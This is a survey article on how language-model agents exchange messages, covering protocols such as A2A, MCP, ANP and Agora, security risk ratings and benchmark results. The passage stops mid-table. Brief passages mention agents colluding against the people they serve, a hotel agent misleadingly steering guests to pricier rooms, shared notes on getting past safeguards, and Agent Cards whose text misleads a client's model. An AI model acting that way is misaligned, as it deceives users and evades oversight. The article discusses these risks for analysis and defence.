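# Communication between language-model agents and the evaluation of their cooperation

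## How language-model agents exchange messages

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop, with tools and memory, to carry out a task. The model reads the task, chooses a step, takes it through a tool (such as a search, a command or a file edit) and reads the result, then repeats the process until it finishes or its budget runs out. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) lists an agent's usual parts as the model, short-term and long-term memory, planning, tools and the means of carrying out actions.

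Developers often assign several agents to one job. For example, one agent may read network logs while another monitors hardware sensors, and neither can find the cause of a fault without the other's information. A message is any output of one agent that another agent receives as input. A channel is any route a message takes between agents: a direct message, a post on a forum such as the message board that OpenAI's agents shared, or a file in a common folder. The definition is deliberately broad so that it counts a note left in a shared file as communication, whatever the file was for.

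A communication protocol is a set of agreed rules for how agents find one another, format their messages and take turns. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) describe any protocol as specifying what data to send, how to structure it, and when to send or acknowledge it. A current example is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed for agents from different makers.

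A team's structure determines which agents can send messages to which others. Every agent may be able to message every other, or all messages may pass through an orchestrator, an agent that assigns parts of the work to subagents. The structure can stay fixed or change during the work. A swarm is a group of many agents working in a shared environment, usually without a fixed hierarchy.

### Delivery, meaning and choice

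Suppose two agents need to decide whether to replace a part in a broken machine. One knows the error code on the display, and the other has the service manual, which lists whether each code requires a new part. The first agent reports error 17 and asks whether it requires a new part. The second looks up the code and answers yes. Three separate things have to go right for this exchange to work.

Delivery means getting the complete text of a message to the right address, and it works the same way for any content. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes this layer as moving data "without assuming anything about their meaning".

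The agents also need a shared format and a shared meaning. The manual holder has to pick out the code and the question, and "error 17" has to refer to the same fault for both agents. Yuan and colleagues treat format and meaning as separate layers because a correctly formatted message can still mislead. In their example, software can deliver and parse an instruction to book a flight to Springfield, but a human travel agent would ask whether the customer wants Illinois or Massachusetts. In their April 2026 comparison of 18 protocols, most supported delivery and format well, but only a few, including A2A, had explicit provisions for asking what a message meant.

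A protocol mostly leaves agents to choose what to say and when. In the example, the agent with the code spoke first. If the manual holder had gone first, it would have had to send the whole manual, since it could not know which entry mattered. The theory of communication complexity quantifies this difference. For a manual of K yes-or-no entries, the length of a one-way message that can reliably answer any question must grow in proportion to K. If the agent with the code asks first, the question takes about log₂ K bits and the reply takes one. With 64 entries, the exchange takes 7 bits, compared with on the order of 64 for the one-way message.

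Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, ran this exchange in November 2026 with two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. When agents could deliver only 64 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), pairs that asked first answered all 100 questions correctly, while one-way messages led to 74 correct answers. The advantage disappeared when a program packed a manual of up to 64 entries into a code that fitted the same limit. The method also depends on the agent asking its question. Gemma-4-E4B-it, a model from another family, left the question out in 32 of 50 exchanges and ended with 35 correct answers, two fewer than with the one-way method.

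An agent can also send true statements that are useless. Chu and Shen describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived, with two types equally likely. If each reports only its own estimate of the chance of a match, both report 50% whatever they have seen, and neither learns anything. Naming the connectors would tell them whether the two match. In a fuller version of the task, which also involved comparing capacities and temperatures, a standard statistical rule for combining the Qwen agents' estimates got 44 of 60 cases right. A model that read the underlying specifications got all 60. The agents had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from what they had been told to send.

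### From labelled messages to free text

Researchers were writing standards for agent communication long before language models. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US research programme on sharing knowledge between expert systems. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML*, describe a message as content inside a wrapper. The main item on the wrapper is a "performative", a label for the speech act, which is what a speaker does by saying something, such as asking, asserting or promising. A message asking for an airport's location contains the label "ask-one", the query in some formal language, and the name of the ontology, or vocabulary, that defines the query's terms. KQML reserved about two dozen performatives, including "tell" and "subscribe", but in 1994 these labels had only informal definitions.

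The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) defined 22 communicative acts for its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL, including request, inform, agree and refuse. The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines them with logical formulas about what the sender believes and intends. In one example, an agent asks another to deliver a box to a certain location, and the other agrees but adds that the job has low priority. A companion standard, the *Request Interaction Protocol* (FIPA, 2002), sets the order of turns. After a request, the receiver either refuses or agrees, and if it agrees, it later reports failure or success.

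This was precise, but it required agents to share a formal vocabulary in advance. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that a FIPA message named its vocabulary but offered no way to reconcile different vocabularies. The definitions raised another difficulty because an agent's beliefs and intentions are hidden, which Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) report as a common criticism in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*. If "inform" is correct only when the sender believes the statement, nobody else can check whether the sender used the label properly.

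Language models removed much of the need for a fixed vocabulary, because they can read and write ordinary sentences. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of a Hop*, see this as the shift from the older languages to the present protocols. An agent can now write "take the box to the loading bay, no hurry" to another company's agent without anyone first defining the term "loading bay". The Natural Language Interaction Protocol, an Ecma International standard, uses ordinary language as its main medium, and *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) places it in a family that goes back to KQML and FIPA-ACL.

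When agents exchange free text, a language model often has to infer from the wording whether a message is a request or an assertion, and it can get this wrong. FIPA messages carried a label that let the receiver distinguish the two.

### Ability and readiness to cooperate

FIPA acknowledged in the specification of its language that an agent can ask another to stop an action, but that nothing in the meaning of the message guarantees the other will stop. The receiving agent can understand the request perfectly and still ignore it.

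Cooperative capability is how well agents can reach a joint goal when they try to. Willingness to cooperate is how readily an agent helps others when it is able to. A team's final score does not distinguish between the two. If a team fails because an agent never mentioned a decisive fact, the agent may have withheld it or may not have noticed that the others lacked it.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions in which the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option and each agent also holds facts that the others need. On three of these tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 23% of the time after discussion. Instructions to be cooperative or very cooperative made no real difference, giving 20% and 24%. On a set of 18 tasks, forcing every agent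 to disclose all its facts at the start raised accuracy from 4% to 93%. The agents could therefore use the facts once they had them, but urging them to be helpful did not bring the facts out. This points to a gap in capability rather than willingness, in that the agents did not work out what the others were missing.

Agents that work together very well may also collude against the people they serve or against third parties. A test of capability will not reveal this.

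### What a fair test compares

If a team of agents exchanges messages and scores 60 out of 100, the score alone does not show whether the messages helped.

A test of whether communication helps a team needs a baseline score from the same team when its members cannot communicate. The agents in the baseline should get as much opportunity to think, since a second look at a problem can improve an answer without any message. Li, Yang and colleagues controlled for this in *Beyond Final Accuracy* (October 2026). Their Qwen3-4B agents first answered medical exam questions alone and then revised their answers, some with a message from another agent and some without. When the revising agent's first answer was wrong and the other agent's was right, revision without a message corrected 7% of the answers, compared with 80% when the message contained the other agent's full reasoning.

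Communication helps agents less when they can all see the whole scene. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), agents with a full view did about as well in most conditions whether or not they talked. When each agent saw only part of the scene, those that talked were clearly faster.

The other reference point is the solo ceiling, the score of one agent that has all the information and does the whole task. The distance from the silent baseline to the solo ceiling is the headroom, the room that communication has to improve things. The useful figure is the share of it that the team recovers:

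share of headroom = (talking team − silent team) ÷ (solo ceiling − silent team)

Suppose the silent team scores 50, the talking team 60, and the fully informed single agent 95. The team could have gained 45 points by pooling what its members knew. It gained 10 of those points (22%) by talking and missed the other 35.

HiddenBench uses the same three scores. It classifies a model as strong at collective reasoning only if the fully informed agent scores above 80% and discussion recovers more than 40% of the headroom. Gemini-2.5-Pro passed, recovering 59%. GPT-4.1 recovered 31% on the three tasks mentioned above. Both models are now old, so these figures illustrate the method better than they describe current agents.

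A model can perform worse with the full context than with less of it, so full context is not a reliable ceiling on performance. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with its own limited view, a short message from a larger model, or the full raw context. On ContextBench, which tests the use of code context, the full context more than halved the model's score. On ToolSandbox, which tests tool use, the full context helped slightly and the messages lowered the score.

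| Test and model | Silent | With messages | Fully informed | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50 | 60 | 95 | 22% |
| HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 (3 tasks) | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 31% |
| HiddenBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro (65 tasks) | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 | 59% |
| ContextBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 77.5 | 29.4 | none: the "ceiling" is below the baseline |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9 | 65.3 | 90.3 | none: headroom of only 1.4 points |

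For the ContextBench scores, the formula gives minus 42%, although the messages helped. The share is meaningful only when the fully informed agent clearly beats the silent team. The results also depend on which model writes the messages. When Xie and colleagues replaced the larger sender with another Qwen3.5-9B, the ContextBench score fell to 56.5, below the silent run, but the ToolSandbox score rose to 91.7. Part of the apparent benefit of communication may come from having a larger model in the team.

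Teams also tend to use more text than single agents, and models often do better when they can write more before answering. A fair comparison therefore needs an equal token budget, meaning the same allowance of text for both. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the number of thinking tokens equal on questions that take several steps of reasoning. With 500 tokens, the average score across four models and two question sets was 39.0% for single agents, 37.6% for teams working in sequence and 38.0% for debating teams. The teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either arrangement to reason usefully.

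Tran and Kiela give a mathematical reason to expect this. The messages in such a team derive from the full context, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does, and may well contain less. The argument assumes that the single agent uses the context perfectly. Qwen3.5-9B did not do so on ContextBench, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when material is too long or cluttered for a single agent to use well.

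Evaluations need to report limits on message length and limits on thinking separately. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, a manual of 1,024 entries fitted into a 256-token message. The larger Qwen model received the whole manual and answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With a thinking limit eight times as large, it answered all 25 correctly.

### Why one channel carries help, errors and attacks

The KQML routers of 1994 forwarded messages without inspecting their content. This made them useful for any pair of agents, but they also forwarded false statements along with true ones. Even a format check cannot catch a false statement that is correctly formatted, so the receiving agent has to judge whether a message is true.

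Agents are not very good at judging the messages they receive. In the medical-question experiment by Li and colleagues, full reasoning made senders more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. When only the sender was right, receivers corrected their answer 39% of the time after seeing a bare answer and 80% of the time after reading the full reasoning. When only the receiver was right, receivers kept their correct answer 80% of the time after seeing a bare answer but only 42% of the time after reading the full reasoning. Longer discussion does not reliably solve the problem, since groups can also amplify errors that their members share or settle early on a persuasive wrong answer (*Consilience*, 2026).

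Agents can also spread methods of attack through the channels they use for ordinary work. In experience sharing, agents save effort by telling each other what they tried and what worked. The same file can hold an accurate, reusable note on how to repair a failing program and another on how to get past a safeguard. Greater capability doesn't protect against the second note, because an agent that is better at learning from others can make more use of it.

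## The Agent2Agent standard

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent hand a task to another, even if different companies built them. It covers how the first agent finds the second, how they format messages and how both keep track of the work. The A2A Protocol Working Group defines the current version, 1.0, in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

The main argument for a common standard is that it reduces the number of connections engineers must build. Without one, engineers in supply chains and finance had to write new code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). A group of n systems contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 systems need up to 190 connectors. With a common standard, each system needs only one implementation, for a total of 20. Adding a twenty-first system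 would require up to 20 new connectors without the standard, but one new implementation with it.

A full implementation takes more work than a simple connector. If it takes k times as much, the standard saves work when (n − 1)/2 is greater than k, where n is the number of systems. With k = 5, that means at least 12 systems. The saving is smaller if most of the systems never need to reach each other.

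### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a traveller asks a travel agent for a hotel room, and the travel agent contacts a hotel's agent. Both are language-model agents, and the messages below are invented.

The travel agent starts by downloading the hotel agent's Agent Card, a public file at a fixed location on the hotel's web domain. The card gives the hotel agent's name, the addresses where it accepts messages, the login method it requires and a list of its skills. One skill is "Reserve a room", with the sample request "a double room for two nights in May". The card lists the addresses in order of preference, and the travel agent uses the first one whose technical format it supports. The travel agent gets its login credentials outside A2A.

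The travel agent then sends a message: "Book a double room for the nights of 14 and 15 May, at most €150 a night." The message has an ID, a marker showing that it comes from the requesting side, and one or more parts, each holding text, a file or structured data.

The hotel agent can answer a simple question, such as whether there is parking, with a single message. For a booking, it creates a task, which is a record with its own ID and a current state. The travel agent's call normally stays open until the task ends or pauses. For a longer job, the travel agent can ask for an immediate reply, then check the state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the hotel agent an address to send them to.

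Two rooms fit the request, so the hotel agent changes the task's state to "input required" and attaches the question "Courtyard at €120 or sea view at €145?" The travel agent replies "Courtyard" and includes the task's ID, which connects the answer to the booking.

Finally, the hotel agent changes the state to "completed" and attaches an artifact, A2A's term for what a task produces. The artifact contains a short confirmation and a structured record with the booking number and the total price of €240. Under the specification, agents should deliver results as artifacts because messages are unreliable for critical information. A client that loses its connection and reconnects may miss some messages.

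A completed task accepts no further messages. If the traveller later wants breakfast, the travel agent starts a new task and can link it to the first through a shared context ID.

A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected, or pause because the hotel agent needs permission, for example to charge a card. The travel agent can pass that request to whoever gave it the job. Credentials should then go directly to the agent that needs them, because any agent that relayed them could read them. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) counts nine task states: four final, two paused, two active and a placeholder.

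These states convey some of the same information as FIPA's labels, since "rejected", "working", "failed" and "completed" closely match the replies in its request protocol. However, A2A labels the task and not each message, so the hotel agent's "sea view at €145" could be a firm offer or just information. As with FIPA, the travel agent can ask the hotel agent to stop, but the standard does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

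### What the other agent cannot see

A2A is designed for opaque execution, which means that agents work together based on what they declare and send, without sharing their reasoning, plans, memory or tools. So the hotel can keep its pricing rules private and replace its language model without changing anything for the travel agent.

The drawback is that the travel agent has little to check. If the hotel agent replies that the courtyard rooms are full, that may be true, or the hotel agent may have misread its database or be steering guests towards more expensive rooms. The travel agent receives the same message in all three cases. A "completed" status is also only the hotel agent's own report, so the travel agent needs another source, such as the hotel's reservation system, to confirm the booking.

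The card is weak evidence of competence, since a hotel agent with a well-written card can attract bookings that it handles badly. Skills are described by name, description, tags and examples, but A2A gives them no agreed meaning (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*, part 2). Developers have to ask a model to match tasks to agents or write their own matching rules. There is also no standard registry of agents.

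Version 1.0 specifies how a provider can sign its card with a cryptographic key, so that a client can detect later changes. Signing is optional, and Ghumare points out that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. Security researchers have warned of cards that imitate a trusted agent's card and of cards whose text misleads the client's model. A signature helps against imitation if the client already knows the real agent's key, but it does little against a known partner that signs a misleading card.

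The two agents may also interpret the request differently. For example, the traveller's €150 limit might or might not include city tax. The hotel agent can use the "input required" state to ask, but only if it notices the ambiguity. If it doesn't, the traveller may pay too much even though both agents followed the standard.

Developers have tools for checking whether an agent follows A2A's rules. Passing such a check is not evidence that the agent can cooperate, since it can send valid messages but fail to ask a question important to the task. Evaluators can use the IDs in the task record to link messages and artifacts to the task they belong to. The record may be incomplete, though, because the remote agent decides which messages to keep in the history.

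### When agents belong to different organisations

Who can fix a bad booking depends on who controls the agents. In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, published a study of this problem for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

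- **Singular governance:** One organisation governs every agent. If a hotel chain runs both the travel agent and the hotel agent, it can inspect and change either one.
- **Federated governance:** Several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. On a booking marketplace, the travel company cannot change the hotel's agent, but it can rely on the marketplace's terms.
- **Open environments:** Agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. If the travel agent found the hotel on the open web, there may be no agreement between the companies at all.

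An A2A booking follows the same steps in all three tiers, so using A2A does not restore any of the controls the travel company loses when it moves from the first tier to the third. Reid and colleagues argue that protection in the outer tiers depends increasingly on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

One practice they examine is attribution, which means tracing an outcome to the agents and people whose actions caused it. Suppose the traveller is charged €170 a night. The cause might be the travel agent's wording, the hotel agent's reading of it, or a third agent that the hotel agent consulted. Opaque execution makes the cause harder to find, because the travel company can see its own agent's records and the messages exchanged, but not what happened inside the hotel's system.

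### How other protocols divide the work

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. It standardises how software describes a tool's function, inputs and outputs. The A2A specification presents MCP as complementary to A2A. In the example, the travel agent would use A2A to reach the hotel agent, which might then use MCP to search the hotel's room database.

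The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) puts more weight on identity than A2A, which relies on ordinary web logins and certificates. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers in ANP. The lowest uses decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove its identity with a cryptographic key and without a central authority. The middle layer lets agents agree on which protocol to use, and the top layer covers discovery, descriptions of abilities and the tasks themselves. ANP would give the travel agent stronger evidence that it had reached the same hotel agent as last month, but no more evidence of how good that agent was at booking rooms.

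Agora lets the agents settle the format themselves. Its designers wanted it to handle many kinds of message, keep costs low and need little human work to set up, but these aims conflict. Agora therefore uses protocol documents, which are written rules that agents can negotiate, change and share with agents they have never met. After many bookings in free text, the travel and hotel agents might agree on a document with fields for dates, room type and maximum price including tax. This would prevent the confusion over tax in later bookings, provided that one of the agents had noticed the confusion.

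A2A also differs from the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which relies mainly on ordinary language. A2A allows ordinary language too, but puts it inside a task with a fixed set of states.

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) was a closer competitor, since it had the same purpose as A2A. It merged into A2A in August 2025.

### Weaknesses by type

Anbiaee and colleagues compared the security of MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. They assessed twelve risks across the stages of setting up, running and updating an agent. They rated each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two. Products of 1 or 2 counted as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

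The table gives their main reasons for six of the risks.

| Type of weakness | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | No strict check | Standard web logins limit misuse | Agents declare their own identity | Cryptographic identity |
| Unique names | Not enforced | Not enforced globally | Not enforced | Built into the identifiers |
| Tampering with set-up information | No required check | Protection depends on the deployment | Changes can go undetected | Partial checks |
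| Control over shared data | Tools receive the full context | Agents may share too much | Negotiation can reveal extra information | Encryption of context is optional |
| Too much traffic | Isolation limits the damage | Flooding can disrupt coordination | Unexpected costs and delays | Delays, but no collapse |
| Old credentials after an update | No forced withdrawal | Replacement possible but not required | Old roles can persist | Identity checks limit their reach |

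A2A ranked in the middle of the four protocols for risk. Its risks were moderate during operation, while those of MCP and Agora were high overall. ANP did best during set-up because of its cryptographic identities, but its results during operation were mixed. All four had medium to high risk during updates, when new versions have to work with old permissions.

These ratings are expert judgements about the designs and do not measure how often attacks succeed. One of them needs updating for A2A 1.0, because Anbiaee and colleagues treated Agent Cards as unsigned and providers can now sign them. Protection still depends on the deployment, as they concluded, since a signature helps only if the provider adds one and the client checks it.

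Most of the weaknesses in the table concern identity, permissions and data handling. Fixing them would make it harder to impersonate the hotel, but would not stop the real hotel agent from making a mistake or giving a misleading answer.

### From launch to version 1.0

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, on 23 June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow were also among the founding organisations. A2A and ACP merged that August, which the Agentic AI Foundation presents as a sign that the field was moving towards one shared standard.

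Version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026. It let a card list several addresses and formats in order of preference, set exact rules for signing cards, and allowed a client to list its tasks. Ghumare notes that before this version, a client that lost its task IDs also lost the work. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP.

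The new version also changed the message format, so software written only for version 0.3 cannot read version 1.0 messages. An agent has to support both versions to communicate with software that uses either one. The official JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification. Corti's *What is the A2A Protocol* states that the company's service still implements version 0.3. Having to support both versions reduces the benefit of a common standard. If all 20 systems had to do so, they would need 40 implementations, which is still far fewer than 190 connectors.

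### How much organisations use it

More than 150 organisations backed A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Later that month, Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support for version 1.0 in the company's toolkit for building agents. Google's and Amazon's cloud platforms can also host A2A agents.

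Support of this kind makes A2A available but does not show how often agents use it. The most specific examples of use come from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project and has an interest in its success. Huawei has adopted A2A as the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect to phone assistants this way, so a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. The foundation also reports production use in finance and supply chains but does not give the number of tasks or messages.

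Reid and colleagues found much less activity when they consulted companies in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents. Many organisations had several agents, but few had deliberately built systems in which agents coordinated. Reid and colleagues had yet to see an organisation use explicit protocols to connect different agents across several business functions.

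Some customer-service systems passed a query from one agent to a specialist agent. Usually the first agent handed over the full context and stopped, so the two exchanged little and had little chance to misunderstand each other. Coding tools started several worker agents at once, but an orchestrator in the same product directed them.

The two accounts can both be right. The consultations covered only a selection of companies, and a phone platform with one dominant owner can impose a standard much more easily than a group of independent firms can agree on one. Together, the accounts suggest that by mid-2026 A2A had real uses on some large platforms, while planned cooperation between agents was still uncommon in ordinary businesses.

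Agents in those businesses could still affect one another without a protocol. Reid and colleagues note that assistants working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. An A2A task record would not include those interactions.

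## Benchmarks that compare protocols

Researchers compare protocols by giving the same tasks to the same agents and changing only the protocol that carries their messages. Such tests are needed because A2A's long list of backers does not show that it works better than its rivals. Every run also depends on the software that implements the protocol, the model that writes the messages and the prompts that instruct the model, so a difference in scores may come from any of these.

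### How ProtocolBench works

Du, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ProtocolBench*, compared A2A, ANP, Agora and IBM's ACP in four scenarios. The first version appeared in October 2025.

The first scenario uses document questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. A planner model sets up a team of two, four or eight agents, depending on the difficulty, and fixes the route their messages take. The agents extract facts from documents and combine them. A second model judges whether the answer is right and grades the work from 1 to 5.

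Streaming Queue tests speed. An orchestrator has 1,000 independent questions and four subagents, each of which takes a new question as soon as it finishes its previous one.

In Fail-Storm Recovery, eight agents form a ring. Each holds one question and a random piece of text. The agents forward a question for up to eight steps, until it reaches an agent with matching text. Every two minutes the test software kills three agents, which start reconnecting two seconds later.

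In Safety Tech, two agents playing doctors discuss ten medical cases while the test software probes their connection for weaknesses, such as accepting an invalid certificate.

Du and colleagues kept the model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct), prompts, hardware, workload and time limits the same. They changed only the adapter, the software layer that connects the agents to a protocol. Task success is the average number of GAIA tasks solved, and completion time is the time the team needs to empty the queue. Recovery time is measured from the kill until the last agent has reconnected. They also defined message overhead in bytes, but their main results contain no byte counts, so their evidence on overhead is limited to time.

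### Results by scenario

| Measure | ACP | A2A | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: tasks solved (average) | 5.25 | 9.29 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| GAIA: quality (1–5) | 2.27 | 2.51 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| Queue: completion time (minutes) | 40.28 | 40.45 | 47.38 | 54.97 |
| Queue: mean response time (seconds) | 9.66 | 9.70 | 11.36 | 13.14 |
| Queue: fastest response (seconds) | 6.88 | 6.94 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
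| Failures: questions answered before (%) | 14.76 | 14.74 | 14.88 | 14.91 |
| Failures: questions answered after (%) | 13.64 | 14.57 | 12.94 | 12.12 |
| Failures: recovery time (seconds) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Security: features present (of 5) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Agora took 36.5% longer than ACP to finish the queue. This reflects the gap in response time, because four subagents sharing 1,000 questions handle about 250 each, which takes 40.25 minutes at ACP's 9.66 seconds per reply and 54.75 minutes at Agora's 13.14 seconds. The extra 3.5 seconds per reply under Agora needs explaining. The difference between ACP and A2A was too small to be statistically significant.

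Du and colleagues attribute the slower replies to the extra work that ANP and Agora do on each request, such as encryption or choosing a routine. When they timed the adapters alone with four subagents, encoding and decoding a message took 0.13 milliseconds for ACP and 4.00 for Agora, a difference of about a thousandth of the gap in reply times. Session handling or encryption could account for some of the rest, but the fastest replies suggest that the amount of work the model did also differed. The fastest reply took 6.88 seconds under ACP and 0.24 under ANP. A heavier protocol cannot make a model answer almost thirty times faster, so some replies in those runs were probably very short or did not come from the model at all.

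A repeat of the queue test with GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-flash put the protocols in the same order. However, its reported times range from 0.1 to 4 milliseconds, which is far too short for these models to write an answer and very close to the encoding times. The repeat therefore supports the order for encoding but provides little evidence about a gap of several seconds.

Du and colleagues attribute A2A's lead on GAIA to its light messages, which suit work done in turns. Lighter messages save time, but it is less clear why they would make answers correct more often when the same model reads the same text. Delays could cause failures by pushing runs past the time limits. All four protocols have low average quality grades, between 2.1 and 2.6. Under the judge's instructions, a 3 means sound work with a wrong final answer, and a 2 means incomplete or incorrect communication.

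After failures, A2A kept 98.9% of its earlier answer rate, compared with 92.4% for ACP, 87.0% for ANP and 81.3% for Agora. The prompts told agents to report a find if their text shared any word with the question, so the rate shows whether messages were still getting through, not whether the answers were right. Du and colleagues describe it in similar terms. Their account of how the protocols recovered is inconsistent. In the main text, each protocol uses its own method of retrying and reconnecting, but in the list of fixed settings, those methods are switched off and one shared layer handles recovery. If the list is correct, the nearly identical recovery times are to be expected.

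The security results depend heavily on configuration. Agora has all five features because Du and colleagues hardened its connections themselves. Anbiaee and colleagues judged Agora's design instead and rated its risk as high.

### How the router picks a protocol

Because no protocol performed best in every scenario, Du and colleagues built ProtocolRouter, which chooses a protocol for each module of a system. A module can be a single agent or a group, such as the eight agents in the failure test.

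The router is a language model that reads a description of the system and applies fixed rules. It first removes any protocol that fails a hard requirement, such as end-to-end encryption for a module that handles patient records. It then compares the remaining protocols on identity and confidentiality, the kind of operation, and the kind of interaction, such as streaming or long jobs. If protocols are still tied, it picks the one whose defining feature comes first in the description. When neighbouring modules use different protocols, a small program translates between them, which took 0.8 milliseconds per message in a local test. The translation cannot extend one protocol's encryption to a link that lacks it.

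Du and colleagues tested these choices on 60 written scenarios with 180 modules in total, each module designed to have exactly one correct protocol. The router chose correctly for 71.2% of modules when it used only the protocols' features, and for 81.7% when it also used past performance data to break ties. It got every module right in 63.3% of the scenarios, but in only 25% of those with five modules.

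They then ran the router's choices in the original tests. Recovery time in the failure test fell from 8.00 to 6.55 seconds, or 18.1%, and the queue finished in 2,375 seconds instead of 2,417. The router had picked A2A for the failure test and ACP for the queue, the same protocols as the baselines it beat, so neither gain can come from a better choice of protocol. The gains must come from other software in the router's set-up or from variation between runs. Because recovery time changed by 18% with no change of protocol, gaps of similar size between protocols are weak evidence of a real difference.

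On GAIA, the average number of tasks solved rose from 9.29 to 9.90, with quality about the same. The router mixed protocols here, but in 144 of 165 runs it used only Agora and ACP, the two with the fewest successes when used alone. Du and colleagues argue that Agora suits the early research and ACP the final step. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the protocol had little effect on how many tasks the agents solved.

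### The cost of one hop

In October 2026, Sinha and colleagues published separate timings for creating a message, connecting, and sending the message under the NLIP and A2A protocols. Their three agents took a transcribed question, chose relevant communities on the forum site Reddit and searched them. Two machines ran the same 19 questions five times each. The table gives the average time in milliseconds for the hop, or message transfer, to the search agent.

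| Software | Apple M1 | Apple M3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| NLIP | 7.24 | 7.55 |
| A2A, official kit | 69.10 | 31.51 |
| A2A, official kit with saved connections | 19.93 | 9.60 |
| A2A, Python-A2A kit | 30.84 | 35.21 |

On the M1, NLIP was more than nine times as fast as the official A2A kit. The kit took 69.10 milliseconds, of which 62.71 were spent connecting and almost none writing the message. Sinha and colleagues attribute the connection time to starting the client and fetching the Agent Card.

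Much of this difference comes from the software that implements the standard. Python-A2A follows the same standard as the official kit and took less than half as long on the M1, but slightly longer on the M3 Pro. Saving connections for reuse brought the official kit close to NLIP on the M3 Pro. In another run on that machine, with 200 longer questions, this setup was slightly slower than NLIP on one hop and slightly faster on the other. On the M1, saving connections made sending slower, for reasons Sinha and colleagues could not explain.

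The difference is small once the model's running time is included. On a third machine, the whole sequence took 778 milliseconds with NLIP, 781 with Python-A2A and 859 with the official kit. In ProtocolBench's queue, where a reply takes about 10 seconds, an extra 60 milliseconds would add 0.6%. The time each hop takes could matter more in a system that makes hundreds of quick tool calls with little model work between them. All the runs were sequential, so they do not show how the protocols perform with many messages at once.

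Distance between agents also adds delay. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026) timed the handshake, meaning everything an agent does before it can send its first real request. The tests used a simulated network on which a message and its reply take 50 milliseconds. A2A 1.0 needed one exchange and took 61 milliseconds. MCP's older handshake needed three exchanges and took 230 milliseconds, which a July 2026 revision reduced to two exchanges and 122 milliseconds. On a second contact, an A2A client that had kept the Agent Card needed no exchange before its first request.

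Without the simulated delay, A2A's handshake took 2.8 milliseconds with version 1.1.2 of the official kit. Sinha and colleagues measured connection times of 26 to 63 milliseconds with version 0.3.23. The two timings do not cover exactly the same steps, but they suggest that much of the earlier connection time came from the kit.

A model also uses tokens to read a description of another agent's abilities. For 200 abilities, Varshney counted 4,891 tokens in A2A, 15,618 in MCP and 21,405 in ACP. A2A uses fewer tokens than MCP partly because its cards leave out the exact inputs and outputs that MCP specifies.

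### MCP, A2A and hybrid designs

For *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) built three versions of a program that reports on the health of open-source software projects. In the MCP version, one agent called four tools. In the A2A version, an orchestrator gave work to four subagents in parallel. The hybrid version chose between these two designs based on keywords in the question. All three used Claude Sonnet 4, and each answered 30 questions five times, for a total of 450 runs in March 2026 or earlier.

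| Questions | Measure | MCP only | A2A | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Time (seconds) | 8.9 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| | Tokens | 4,671 | 1,988 | 4,040 |
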